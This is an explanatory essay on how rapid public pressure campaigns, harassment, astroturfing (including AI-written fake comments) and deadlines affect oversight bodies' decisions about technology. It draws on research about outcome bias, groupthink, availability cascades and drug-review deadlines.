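# Rapid public pressure campaigns and the quality of high-stakes technology decisions

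## What counts as a pressure campaign, and what makes a decision good

A rapid pressure campaign is a surge of public demands, organised or spontaneous, that builds within hours or days and asks a named decision-maker for a specific decision. These campaigns matter most when they reach an oversight body, meaning any board, agency or panel, in a company or government, with a formal say over whether and how people use a technology. Such a body often has to act before the facts are known. Psychologists and political scientists have studied parts of this problem for decades, mainly by asking how groups of officials decide in a crisis and whether careful procedure leads to better results.

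In a hypothetical case, a regional health authority uses software to rank emergency patients by urgency. On Monday a newspaper reports that a man died after the software placed him low in the queue. The director has until Friday to decide whether to switch the software off in eleven hospitals. Nobody knows yet whether the software went wrong or a nurse typed in the wrong blood pressure. Ranking patients by hand will lengthen the wait for everyone. By Tuesday night the director has 9,000 messages, most demanding that she switch the software off. A handful come from doctors who describe similar errors. About thirty contain threats, one of which includes her home address. On Wednesday the health minister's office calls to ask how soon the story will go away.

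### Criticism, harassment and pressure from above

Most of the 9,000 messages are criticism and protest, and the director has no grounds to complain about them. She holds power on behalf of the people writing to her, and they are entitled to ask what she is doing with it. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech and the right to petition the government, even when petitions are angry, numerous or badly timed. The criticism is also useful to her, because the doctors' messages may contain the best evidence she will get before Friday.

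Harassment is repeated abuse, intimidation or threats aimed at a person. It includes doxxing, which means publishing someone's private details, such as a home address, so that others can reach them. Tone doesn't reliably distinguish harassment from criticism. A polite note that mentions which school a decision-maker's children attend is intimidation, while "You will have blood on your hands if you leave this running" is harsh criticism of a decision.

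The minister's call belongs to a third category, pressure from political superiors and investors. They can dismiss an official, cut a budget or sell their shares, so one call is enough, and the public may never learn of it. Some of this pressure is proper, since a minister may have the legal authority to instruct the director, and shareholders may question a company's board. The pressure becomes a problem when the caller wants the story to end and has no view on the software.

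One campaign often contains all three, partly because of its size. If one writer in 300 makes threats, 9,000 messages will include thirty threats, even though almost everyone behaved well. The volume also leads to pressure from above, because the minister's office calls when it sees the coverage. All of this reaches the director in the same week. She will miss the doctors if she treats the whole inbox as abuse, but treating it all as public opinion would give thirty people who threatened her a hearing they have not earned.

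### A good decision and a good outcome

Decision quality is how well a decision used the evidence and options available at the time, regardless of the outcome. The psychologists Baron and Hershey (1988) argued in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* that information arriving only after a decision has no bearing on its quality.

In one of their examples, chest pain has forced a 55-year-old man to stop work. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the surgery. He can expect to live ten more years without the operation and 13.8 (0.92 × 15) with it, if the life expectancy of 70 applies only to those who survive surgery. Surgery is the better choice for most people in his position, even though some who choose it will die from it.

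People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. Baron and Hershey asked 20 students to rate the physician's decision to operate on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died, although the students saw the same odds both times. The students also read similar pairs of stories about other medical choices, for 140 comparisons in all. They rated the decision higher when the outcome was good in 44% of comparisons, higher when it was bad in 9%, and equally in the rest. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom read only one ending. The gap was larger than in the original, between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations, and was 0.64 even among people who said that outcomes should not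 count.

Outcomes are some evidence of how good a decision was. Baron and Hershey concede that when an evaluator cannot tell what the decision-maker knew, a disaster is a reasonable first sign of a bad decision. People can also learn the real odds from the outcomes of many similar decisions. But outcomes become less useful for these purposes as decisions are better documented. If the director writes down on Friday what she knew, which options she weighed and what she expected to happen, a reviewer has much less need to infer her competence from whether another patient dies.

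### Signs of a poor process

Judging a decision apart from its outcome requires looking at how it was made. The most widely used checklist for this comes from the psychologist Irving Janis, who introduced the theory of groupthink in the early 1970s. According to the theory, members of a close-knit group can come to value agreement above a realistic look at their options. Janis compared four failures in American foreign policy, including the Bay of Pigs invasion and the escalation in Vietnam, with two successes, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis (Esser, 1998, *Alive and Well after 25 Years*).

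Janis's theory concerns pressure from inside the group, whereas a rapid pressure campaign comes from outside. His list of defects is useful in both cases because it describes a poor decision process regardless of its cause. *Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) lists seven defects, which the table applies to the health authority.

| Sign of poor process | How it might appear at the health authority |
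|---|---|
| Incomplete survey of alternatives | The director considers "on" and "off", and never a week in which nurses check every ranking |
| Incomplete survey of objectives | The meeting discusses preventing another such death and leaves out waiting times |
| Failure to re-examine the preferred choice | With a draft order on the table, nobody asks what harm switching off could do |
| Failure to re-examine rejected alternatives | An option that looked too slow on Monday stays off the list after new staff become available |
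| Poor information search | Nobody asks the hospital for the software's log of the dead man's case |
| Selective use of evidence | Staff pass on reports of errors and hold back figures on correct rankings |
| No contingency plan | The order does not cover a hospital that runs short of nurses |

Janis's checklist has limits. *The Theory and Practice of Foreign Policy Decision Making* (Renshon and Renshon, 2008) draws on the political scientist Alexander George, who argued that a sound decision does not always need a thorough review of the options. A leader may steer a meeting away from choices already rejected for good reasons. George's example was President Kennedy, who ruled out an accommodating response to the missiles in Cuba after careful preliminary analysis. That could count as a defect on Janis's list. A group can also follow every step and still misunderstand the problem, so Renshon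 and Renshon first ask whether the diagnosis is accurate, and then whether the response fits it.

### Whether better process brings better results

Protecting the decision process from public pressure is worthwhile mainly if process is connected with results. According to Esser, Gregory Herek, Janis and Paul Huth tested this connection in 1987 using 19 international crises between 1947 and 1973 in which US presidents and their advisers had to make decisions. They scored each crisis for the seven signs of poor process and, independently, for how well the outcome served US interests and how it affected the level of international conflict. Decisions that showed more of the signs tended to have worse outcomes on both measures.

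With only nineteen cases, a correlation has to reach about 0.46 to be statistically significant at the conventional 5% level, so the study could detect only a fairly strong relationship and could not estimate its size precisely. Differences in how hard the crises were could also explain a correlation, and scoring cannot rule this out. A hard crisis may both leave officials less time to canvass their options and end worse whatever they do.

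Another difficulty is that anyone who scores a famous crisis already knows how it ended. *Hindsight Bias* (2012) defines hindsight bias as the belief that an event is more predictable once it is known than it was beforehand. One example is a voter who gave Barack Obama a 60% chance of winning in August 2008 and, after the election, recalls having given him at least 80%. Trying to ignore the outcome does not remove the bias. In a 1975 experiment by Baruch Fischhoff, which Baron and Hershey describe, people who knew an outcome had to estimate what probability others without that knowledge would have given it, and their estimates were too high.

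A scorer who knows that a crisis ended in disaster will readily notice a warning that nobody followed up, but may see the same warning as a detail if the crisis ended well. Scoring process and outcome separately stops the scorer from adjusting one score to match the other, but the scorer still knows how the crisis ended, as did the historians and memoirists who wrote the source material. Aldag and Fuller made the related complaint that early support for the theory as a whole came almost entirely from case studies written after the event.

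Welch (1989), in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, reexamined the Cuban missile crisis, the best documented of the 19 cases, and concluded that the 1987 study had relied on accounts that new evidence showed to be incomplete. He also disputed its criteria and conclusions. Herek, Janis and Huth (1989) discussed the same case in *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis*, printed directly after Welch's paper.

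Later work gives the original finding some support. In *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, Schafer and Crichlow (2002) coded 31 decisions made between 1975 and 1993 and asked 21 foreign policy experts to rate the results. How a group was organised and how it handled information were both significantly related to outcomes. Stress and shortage of time had very little effect on either outcomes or the handling of information. This is encouraging for anyone who designs an oversight body, because such a body can choose its procedures even when it can't choose its emergencies. The hindsight problem remains, however, because Schafer and Crichlow coded process from case studies of events long past. Their cases were also foreign policy decisions, which provide little evidence about officials who receive threats at home.

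The evidence is more mixed outside foreign policy. *The Organizational Application of Groupthink and Its Limitations in Organizations* (Choi and Kim, 1999) studied 30 teams in organisations facing an impending crisis. Signs of defective decision making did not significantly predict how well the teams performed, and one cluster of groupthink symptoms was associated with better performance. Team performance is broader than the quality of one decision, so the result does not overturn the foreign policy studies, but it is a reason not to assume they apply to every committee.

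On balance, the evidence makes it likely that a careful process improves the odds of a good decision in cases like these, but nobody has measured well by how much. A study described by Esser suggests that such a process can also work under strain. It examined the jury that tried the carmaker John DeLorean for drug trafficking. Most of the conditions that Janis thought dangerous were present, yet the researchers found no symptoms of groupthink and none of the seven defects, which they credited mostly to the jury's methodical way of working. This is a single case, and a jury has protections that the director of a health authority lacks.

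### Four routes from pressure to decision

Pressure can change a decision by changing the information officials receive. Among nine thousand messages, officials can miss the few from doctors, and staff are sorting messages instead of examining the software's logs. Colleagues who see which outcome the campaign favors may withhold figures that count against it. The campaign can also improve the decision, because the doctors might never have written without it.

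Pressure can also impair officials' thinking. Renshon and Renshon cite experiments in which people threatened with an electric shock tended to offer solutions before considering the available alternatives, which is the first defect in Janis's list. Schafer and Crichlow, by contrast, found that stress made little difference. The difference in setting may explain this, since presidents have practised advisers and established routines that experimental subjects lack.

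An official with good information and a clear head may still choose badly because she could lose her post, her reputation, her agency's budget or her family's safety. Outcome bias makes the problem worse. The director will be blamed if she leaves the software on and a second patient dies, but if she switches it off and patients across eleven hospitals die because of longer queues, those deaths may never be traced to her. She therefore has a reason to switch it off even if her evidence favours keeping it on. Economists call it pandering when officials choose what they think the public wants against their own better information. Janis's checklist can miss this, because the director can survey every option, consult every expert, write a contingency plan and still pick the option that is safest for herself.

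The slowest way a campaign can affect decisions is by changing who stays in the job. Suppose the director decides well on Friday but resigns in the spring because strangers keep driving past her house. The campaign has not changed her decision about the software, but someone else will make the next one, perhaps with less experience, and will know what happened to her. Two deputies who might have applied for the post may decide against it, and a review of Friday's decision would not detect any of these effects.

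## How a campaign forms, how fast it grows and how it can be faked

A campaign like the one against the health authority's director usually starts with an event that is easy to picture, such as one man's death in a queue. People look for someone to hold responsible. Software can't resign or answer a letter, so they name the director, and a general complaint becomes a demand on one person. Accounts with large followings spread her name and the accusation to people who had never heard of the authority, as happened to Australia's eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator. Reporters cover the reaction itself, which brings in people who missed the original event. The director then hears a demand short enough to repeat ("switch it off") from the public, the press and the minister's office at once.

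The steps don't always come in this order. Press coverage gives large accounts something new to share, and a clumsy official statement can set off a second wave larger than the first.

### Availability cascades

An availability cascade is a chain reaction in which a belief about a risk seems more plausible the more often people repeat it. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) bases the idea on the availability heuristic, the mental shortcut of judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. A vivid story makes a risk seem more likely, so people talk about it, which gives others more examples to remember.

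People join a cascade for two reasons. Some know little about the risk and reasonably take other people's alarm as evidence, so they add their voices but no new information. Others have doubts but keep quiet or repeat the popular view because they want approval or fear blame, and so withhold information that would have counted against the belief.

Suppose the director thinks the software is equally likely to be faulty or sound, and that a doctor is four times as likely to report an error if it is faulty as if it is sound. One report raises the probability of a fault from 50% to 80%, and three independent reports raise it to 98%. If the second and third doctors are only repeating what they heard from the first, the probability stays at 80%, however many more people repeat the story.

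Kuran and Sunstein's longest example is Love Canal, an abandoned waterway in Niagara Falls, New York. The Hooker Chemical Company put more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste there between 1942 and 1953, covered it with dirt and sold the land to the local school board for one dollar. A school and more than 200 houses were later built. The canal overflowed in 1976 after years of heavy rain, and tests found low levels of carcinogens in nearby basements. In early 1978 the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) confirmed the findings but judged the levels not threatening.

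That June, frightening articles in the local paper prompted a resident, Lois Gibbs, to start a petition and go from door to door. In August the state health commissioner declared an emergency and sought to move pregnant women and children under two. This alarmed the other residents, who asked why a place too dangerous for a toddler was safe for them. Governor Hugh Carey, who was in a close race for re-election, agreed the same month to relocate 239 families. Scientists who re-examined the evidence began to suggest that the danger was overstated, but people who questioned the prevailing view risked being accused of joining a cover-up. In May 1980 the *New York Times* ran a front-page story on a leaked study of chromosome damage. The study later proved to be flawed. Residents held two EPA officials hostage, and the next day President Carter ordered the relocation of 700 more families. Congress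 passed the Superfund law that year, with $1.6 billion for cleaning up waste sites.

Kuran and Sunstein use the term "availability entrepreneurs" for people who try to start a cascade, such as activists, companies, journalists or officials. In 1989 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, estimated that Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples, would give cancer to one in 4,200 exposed preschool children. The group planned its publicity to reach consumers through many outlets within a short time. The EPA put the risk at one in 111,000 and later at one in 250,000. But demand for apples had already collapsed when the first correction came out, and growers in Washington State lost at least $125 million in six months. Some scientists continued to defend the evidence against Alar.

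### Whether the crowd was wrong

A belief that spreads through a cascade may be true or false. Kuran and Sunstein accept that these campaigns often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems, and one of their examples is the struggle for black civil rights. They also distinguish a cascade from a case in which millions of people independently notice the same serious danger. An official who looks only at the number of messages can't tell these situations apart.

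The evidence on Love Canal looks less clear-cut than it did in 1999, when Kuran and Sunstein wrote that follow-up studies had found no abnormal health trends among residents. *Mortality among Former Love Canal Residents* (Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues, 2008) followed 6,181 people and found total deaths only 4% above the rate in New York State outside New York City, a gap that chance could explain. Deaths from heart attacks were 39% above the state rate but in line with the surrounding county. The study had no data on deaths before 1978, and many participants were still young when it ended. *Reproductive outcomes among former Love Canal residents* (Austin and colleagues, 2011) found a statistically significant excess of premature births among children born there before the relocation. Clapp (2009) argued in *The Love Canal Story Is Not Finished* that the full health effects were still unknown.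 The residents' worst fears and the confident assurances that nothing was wrong both went well beyond the evidence.

Other critics object to treating public fear as a mistake at all. Sunstein's later book *Laws of Fear* recommends giving more authority to politically insulated experts who weigh costs and benefits. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) argue in their review, *Fear of Democracy*, that people's perceptions of risk reflect their cultural values, including their ideas of a good society, and that experts' disagreements also follow cultural lines. On this view, insulating experts removes those values from the law along with any factual errors. Sunstein (2006) replied in *Misfearing* that culture affects perceptions of risk largely through the ordinary limits of human reasoning, so it isn't a rival explanation. Kahan and Slovic (2006) answered in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* that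 the dispute is also about whether the law should respond to popular views that experts consider wrong.

The criticism weakens Sunstein's remedy more than the account of how cascades work. In the hospital case, 9,000 messages can't settle whether the software misread a patient's blood pressure, because that is a factual question. But whether a machine should help decide who waits for treatment is partly a question of values, and the people writing in have as much standing to answer it as the director's engineers. Many of the messages will mix the two questions, so her staff have to separate them.

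### How moral accusation turns into abuse

Alice Marwick, a communication scholar, studied how online criticism turns into "networked harassment", in which many people connected through social media harass one person. She interviewed 28 people who had been harassed online and nine employees of social media companies' safety teams. As she describes it, someone first accuses the target of breaking a moral rule. An account with many followers repeats the accusation, and followers who believe in that rule send the target insults or threats. Most of them think they are defending something good, and joining in also shows the group that they belong.

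One of Marwick's interviewees wrote about fat acceptance and asked readers to support her work financially. Members of a hostile forum tried to calculate her working hours and how much she spent on coffee for a conference, to show that she was cheating her donors. She received hundreds of messages a day. One forum member described running into her at a local supermarket and encouraged others to look for her. The accusation of fraud gave people who already disliked her a respectable reason to pursue her.

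The target of such a campaign can receive repeated abuse even if each sender writes only once, and the account that started the surge may have sent no abuse. This makes it hard to assign responsibility, and rules that apply only to repeat offenders will miss most of the abuse the target receives.

Marwick tried to interview people who had taken part in harassment, but none would come forward, so her account of their motives relies on their targets and on platform staff. Most of her interviewees were not public officials, but the account probably applies to officials too, because safety decisions easily attract moral accusations. Residents at Love Canal, for example, shouted at Governor Carey that he was a murderer who was killing their children. Someone who believes that may see sending a threatening message as minor by comparison.

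### How one person can decide the size of a crowd

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model in which each person has a threshold, the number of others who must join before that person will. If 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with a threshold of 0 posts a complaint unprompted. The person with a threshold of 1 sees it and posts another, the person with a threshold of 2 sees both and joins, and this continues until all 100 have taken part.

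If one person's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first person still posts, but nobody is willing to be second, so the crowd stays at one. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51, yet an observer would see mass outrage in the first group and near silence in the second. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) contrast the first group with one whose members are much keener to act but all wait for somebody else to begin. The size of a crowd is therefore a poor guide to how strongly its members feel.

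Real people are less consistent than this, and Macy and Evtushenko found that a small amount of randomness in individual behaviour can make the outcome more predictable. In the second group, one impulsive post from any of the 99 people holding back is enough to bring in everyone else. If each of them has a 1% chance of posting on impulse in any given hour, the chance that at least one does is 63% in the first hour (1 − 0.99⁹⁹) and over 99% within five hours.

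### Speed and volume

Surges of attention have become steeper and shorter. In *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention*, Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues (2019) studied how quickly topics gain and lose popularity. They used records that cover several decades and include data from Google, Reddit and Wikipedia, as well as 43 billion tweets, according to ScienceNordic. A hashtag stayed among the 50 most used for an average of 17.5 hours in 2013 and 11.9 hours in 2016, as University College Cork's *Abundance of information narrows our collective attention span* reports. The researchers attribute the change to the growing amount of content, which uses up people's limited attention faster, and conclude that social media is not the only cause.

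If the campaign against the health authority behaved like an average hashtag from 2016, it would leave the top 50 long before the director's Friday deadline. A decision made on Tuesday night would come when the campaign is loudest and the least is known about the software. But the average includes sport and entertainment, and a hashtag can drop out of the rankings because something newer displaced it, even though the people who used it still want an answer. The director can expect fewer posts within days, but she can't assume that people will be less concerned.

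The number of messages is also a poor measure of how many people agree, because one large account can prompt many of them. Suppose an account with a million followers criticises an official and one follower in a thousand writes to her. She receives 1,000 messages, which feels like a national verdict, although 999,000 followers did not write. Another of Marwick's interviewees was in a similar position after a screenwriter with a million followers shared her criticism of his films. An official who wants to know what the public thinks has to survey a properly drawn sample.

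### Counterfeit pressure

Some of the volume may not come from the public. Astroturfing means making a paid or automated campaign look like spontaneous public feeling. The largest documented case concerns net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all content equally. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules. The New York Attorney General later found that nearly 18 million were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press.

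Broadband companies funded a $4.2 million campaign to repeal net neutrality rules. The campaign hired marketing firms to recruit supporters with gift cards and prize draws, but nearly all of those firms made up the responses, according to the investigators' report (quoted in Common Dreams, 2021). The firms produced 8.5 million fake comments, at about 50 cents each. One bore the name of a man who had died seven years earlier (beSpacific, *Fake Comments*, 2021). Three firms agreed to pay $4.4 million, but investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud (Next TV, *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*).

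Supporters of net neutrality also benefited from fake comments. One college student in California apparently submitted about 7.7 million, as The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality* reports. That is more than a third of all the comments the FCC received and nearly twice the number of genuine ones. The Attorney General published these findings in May 2021, more than three years after the FCC voted to repeal the rules.

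The fake comments of 2017 were fairly crude, which helped investigators find them. Schneier on Security (2021) warned that AI would make it possible to produce convincing fakes on the same scale. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner had already tested this in 2020 with GPT-3, then OpenAI's most advanced language model. Students wrote letters from the left and the right on six issues, including gun control, education and taxes, and the researchers used these to train the model to write its own. They then sent 7,200 state legislators about 35,000 emails, some written by students and some by GPT-3.

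Legislators replied to the human-written letters only about two percentage points more often than to those written by GPT-3, according to Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* reports that on education they were more likely to answer the AI letters. One office asked why a correspondent named Rebecca was describing herself as a single father. A reply shows only that an office thought a letter worth answering, so the experiment can't show whether AI letters change votes. It probably understates how hard AI letters are to detect today, because current models are much less likely than GPT-3 to make errors like the one in Rebecca's letter.

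The South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in Southern California, spent nearly two years developing rules that would put fees on gas-powered water heaters and furnaces. More than 20,000 comments opposing the rules came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for advocacy campaigns, according to a *Los Angeles Times* investigation that Government Technology republished. Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that a consultant with industry ties had hired the company. The district's board rejected the rules by seven votes to five in June 2025.

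When the district's staff contacted a sample of the people named on the comments, at least three said they had not written the message or did not know about it, according to CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate AI* (2026). These denials show that some comments were false, but not how many. A resident who signs a letter they asked a program to draft has still expressed an opinion, but a letter sent in somebody's name without permission is a forgery even if a human wrote it. It is also unclear whether the comments changed the result. The rules would have passed if two members had switched sides, but some of the seven who opposed them may have done so even without the comments.

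AI also makes organised campaigns harder to spot. Researchers and agencies often recognise one by its identical or nearly identical letters, but a language model can word every letter differently. A coordinated set of AI personas, meaning invented people whose accounts an AI system runs, could also post about ordinary life for months before joining a campaign together. In Granovetter's model, a few personas might be enough to set off a large campaign. In the group of 100 where nobody would go second, one fake account that posts a complaint brings the visible total to two. Both people with a threshold of 2 then join, and eventually so does everyone else. All 100 are real people with real opinions, so checking identities would find at most one fake account, even though the campaign would have stopped at one person without it.

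### Whether agencies respond to mass comments

Most mass comments in US rulemaking are probably not astroturf. In *Public Pressure*, Judge-Lord used text-matching methods like those used to detect plagiarism to link millions of comments on draft rules to the groups that organised them. Public interest groups mobilised most of the comments, and a few large organisations dominated.

These campaigns seem to have little direct effect on the rules. *Lost in the flood?* (Balla, Beck and colleagues, 2022) examined 1,049 campaigns during 22 EPA rulemakings between 2012 and 2017. The agency mentioned the campaigns in its written responses, but less often than it mentioned other comments. An earlier version of the research, *Lost in the Flood?* (2019), found that the agency responded to the campaigns to a limited extent in its procedures, but not in the substance of its rules.

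One explanation is that campaign letters contain little that an agency can use. Holm and Goodwin (2025) found that individuals tend to send mass comments with little new information, while organised interests send very long comments that seem designed to build a record for later lawsuits. Campaigns may also ask for larger changes than other commenters do. *When Will They Listen?* found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised about economically important rules. Requests to clarify wording succeeded more than half the time, and requests to change policy succeeded significantly less often. A campaign to scrap a rule may therefore fail because it asks for so much, even if the agency has nothing against form letters.

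The Center for Progressive Reform argues that agencies should give mass comments more weight. It says that individual comments often include detailed reasons, and that borrowing a group's wording doesn't make an opinion less sincere, since companies also pay professionals to draft their comments. These are good reasons to read the comments, but the number of comments doesn't measure public opinion, because the people who write in are self-selected.

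The EPA findings also apply only partly to rapid pressure campaigns. Agency staff write rules over months or years under procedures that require them to consider comments, and the public rarely knows their names. The health authority's director has four days, and her name is in the newspaper. Campaigns can also work through politicians. In *Policy Influence*, Judge-Lord compares what coalitions of lobbying groups asked for with what they got, and examines whether public pressure works on agencies directly or through elected officials. He thinks pressure campaigns probably affect how members of Congress behave, but the groups that organise letters usually lobby Congress at the same time, so the effect of the letters is hard to isolate.

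## What haste, fear and scrutiny do to judgement

The director of the health authority has four days to decide, thirty threats in her inbox and thousands of people watching. Any one of these could affect her judgement on its own. Researchers have mostly studied them separately: haste among drug reviewers and patent examiners, fear in threatened organisations and laboratory studies of stress, and scrutiny in experiments where people have to justify their opinions.

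### Deadlines and drug safety

The best-known evidence on haste comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a new drug before a company can sell it. Until 1992 the FDA could take as long as it liked. A law passed that year let it charge companies for reviews and in return set target times. The FDA had to give an answer within six months on priority drugs, which promise a significant improvement on existing treatments, and within twelve months on standard drugs. Congress cut the target for standard drugs to ten months in 1997. The FDA had to meet the targets 90% of the time or risk losing tens of millions of dollars in fees that paid its staff.

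Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, compared drugs approved in the two months before a review deadline with drugs approved at other times. The drugs approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of receiving a new black-box warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label. Both estimates were imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for withdrawals of 1.3 to 27.8. FDA officials challenged the findings in the same journal within months.

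Carpenter returned to the question with Chattopadhyay and other colleagues in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), using a longer run of data that covered 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. They first checked whether the deadlines had changed the timing of decisions. Among priority drugs still under review, the likelihood of approval was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, then fell nearly twelvefold by the eighth. There was no such peak before 1992. Approvals of standard drugs peaked in the twelfth month under the original deadline and in the tenth after Congress shortened it, which is hard to explain except by the deadline.

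They then looked at what happened to 337 drugs after approval. The odds of a black-box warning were 3.27 times as high for deadline drugs as for other drugs, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high. If 5% of other drugs later received a black-box warning, about 15% of deadline drugs would have. The standard errors again imply wide ranges for these ratios, roughly 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals, because few drugs leave the market for safety reasons.

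The likely cause is that reviewers do some of the most important work last. They settle the wording of the label, including doses and warnings, at the end of a review. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff complained of rushing to finish labels. The agency also consulted its outside advisory committees less often after the deadlines came in. Drugs approved close to a deadline may have been especially likely to go without this consultation, but the effect was statistically significant in only one of two models.

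Drugs were not assigned to the deadline at random, and a drug with a doubtful safety record may take longer to review. Carpenter and colleagues matched deadline drugs with similar drugs approved at other times, which controls only for differences they could measure. In *Time Enough for Safety*, FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli wrote that the 2012 data contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious confounding variables. After they corrected both, the relationship was neither robust nor statistically significant. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, added that most of the easily quantified information in a review does not predict later safety problems, so more time might not have prevented them. But a careful reviewer may also notice things that are hard to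 quantify.

Two further studies found a smaller link between last-minute approval and safety problems. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* followed 222 drugs and biological treatments that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Those approved near a deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety events. Products reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of the others, so speed alone does not seem to be the problem. The quick reviews may have been easy cases, while reviewers who decided near a deadline may have run out of time.

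The other study looks at informal deadlines rather than official ones. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that regulators in America, Europe and Asia approve far more drugs in December than in any other month, although no regulator they knew of had a formal year-end quota. Approvals also rise in the week before Thanksgiving in America, and before Lunar New Year in China, Japan and South Korea. The researchers think reviewers want to finish outstanding work. Drugs approved in December later had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than other drugs approved for the same disease in the same year.

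Drugs approved in December were no more novel than others, which counts against the idea that regulators save hard cases for the end of the year. Companies also didn't seem to time risky applications for a December decision. The problem was worse in years with a bigger December rush. But the American estimate is only borderline significant with the strictest controls, and reports of adverse effects are an imperfect measure of harm. Cohen and colleagues also could not count the patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner, so they don't conclude that the rush does more harm than good.

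Decisions made in a last-minute rush are probably somewhat worse, but the large odds ratios from 2008 and 2012 are a poor guide to how much worse. For the health authority, the equivalent of a rushed label would be a Friday afternoon order for eleven hospitals to switch off the software, with no instructions for how nurses should rank patients instead. Switching it off might be the right choice and still harm people because nobody had time to write those instructions.

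### Less time for each patent

Patent examiners decide whether an invention is new and inventive enough to deserve legal protection. They spend 19 hours on an application on average. Each promotion to a higher pay grade cuts the time the US patent office allows them by about 10 to 15%, so examiners at the top grade get roughly half as long as those at the bottom.

Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, isolated the effect of time by following the same examiners through a series of promotions, each of which gave them fewer hours for each application. An examiner has the same temperament and nearly the same experience just after a promotion as before it, whereas a comparison between busy and less busy examiners could reflect differences in skill or strictness. After these promotions, examiners scrutinised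 applications less and granted more of them, and the additional patents were of below-average quality.

Experience is the main rival explanation. Earlier work by Mark Lemley and Bhaven Sampat, discussed on the law blog Written Description (2014), found that more experienced examiners grant more patents, and not only because strict examiners leave. But experience builds gradually, while an examiner's time allowance drops on the day of promotion. A change in behaviour that coincides with promotions is therefore better evidence of the effect of time than a general rise over a career. Promotion also brings higher pay and more independence, though, and these could affect behaviour too.

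The effect appears to be large. In a later paper based on 1.4 million applications, the same researchers found that examiners at one of the highest grades granted patents at a rate 29% higher than those at one of the lowest, according to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019). They estimated that doubling examination time would lower the office's overall grant rate by 19 percentage points.

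Patent examiners who are short of time grant patents because granting them takes less work than rejecting them. The law presumes that an application meets the requirements, so an examiner who wants to reject it has to find a reason, usually by searching for earlier inventions. Frakes and Wasserman point out that examiners without time for a thorough search may grant a patent they should have rejected. If the law required applicants to prove that nothing similar existed, the same shortage of time would probably lead to more rejections.

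Haste favours whichever option needs the least work or justification, and the rules determine which option that is. If a director must write a reasoned order before she can switch off a piece of software, she will tend to leave it on when she is short of time. But if the software's licence lapses on Friday unless she renews it, she will tend to let it lapse.

Patent examiners and drug reviewers work under routine time limits, with nobody threatening them, and even a rushed drug review lasts months, so they are imperfect comparisons for an official with four days to decide. Schafer and Crichlow also found that shortage of time made little difference in foreign policy crises, which is another reason for caution. This may be because a president can put fifty people on an urgent problem, while a patent examiner mostly works alone. If so, the director's staff, many of whom are sorting messages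 on Tuesday, matter as much as her deadline.

### How threats narrow a group's attention

The most widely cited theory about organisations under threat is the threat-rigidity hypothesis, which Staw, Sandelands and Dutton proposed in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (1981). Amabile and Conti (1999) summarise its definition of a threat as an outside event that people expect to harm their vital interests. A budget cut counts, and so does a campaign to have someone dismissed.

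According to Staw and colleagues' hypothesis, a threat makes people in a group take in less information, from fewer sources, and pay attention to a narrower part of the problem. It also moves control upward, so that fewer and more senior people make the decision. Both changes push the group toward the response it knows best. The hypothesis also covers individuals and whole organisations.

At the health authority, the director might stop reading messages from strangers, cancel the meeting with hospital managers and decide with only her deputy and a lawyer. Each step is reasonable when letters contain threats and meetings leak, but together they cut her off from the nurses who know how the software behaves on a busy night and the doctors whose reports of similar errors arrived among the strangers' messages. The three of them are likely to repeat what the authority did last time, such as suspending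 the system and announcing a review.

Familiar responses are sometimes right. A fire crew benefits from doing what it has practised, and central control can speed up a decision. *Mitigating maladaptive threat rigidity responses to crisis* concludes that habitual responses can be effective but often fail against a large, new and unforeseen threat. Decisions about new technology often involve such threats, because the last crisis may have involved a different kind of system.

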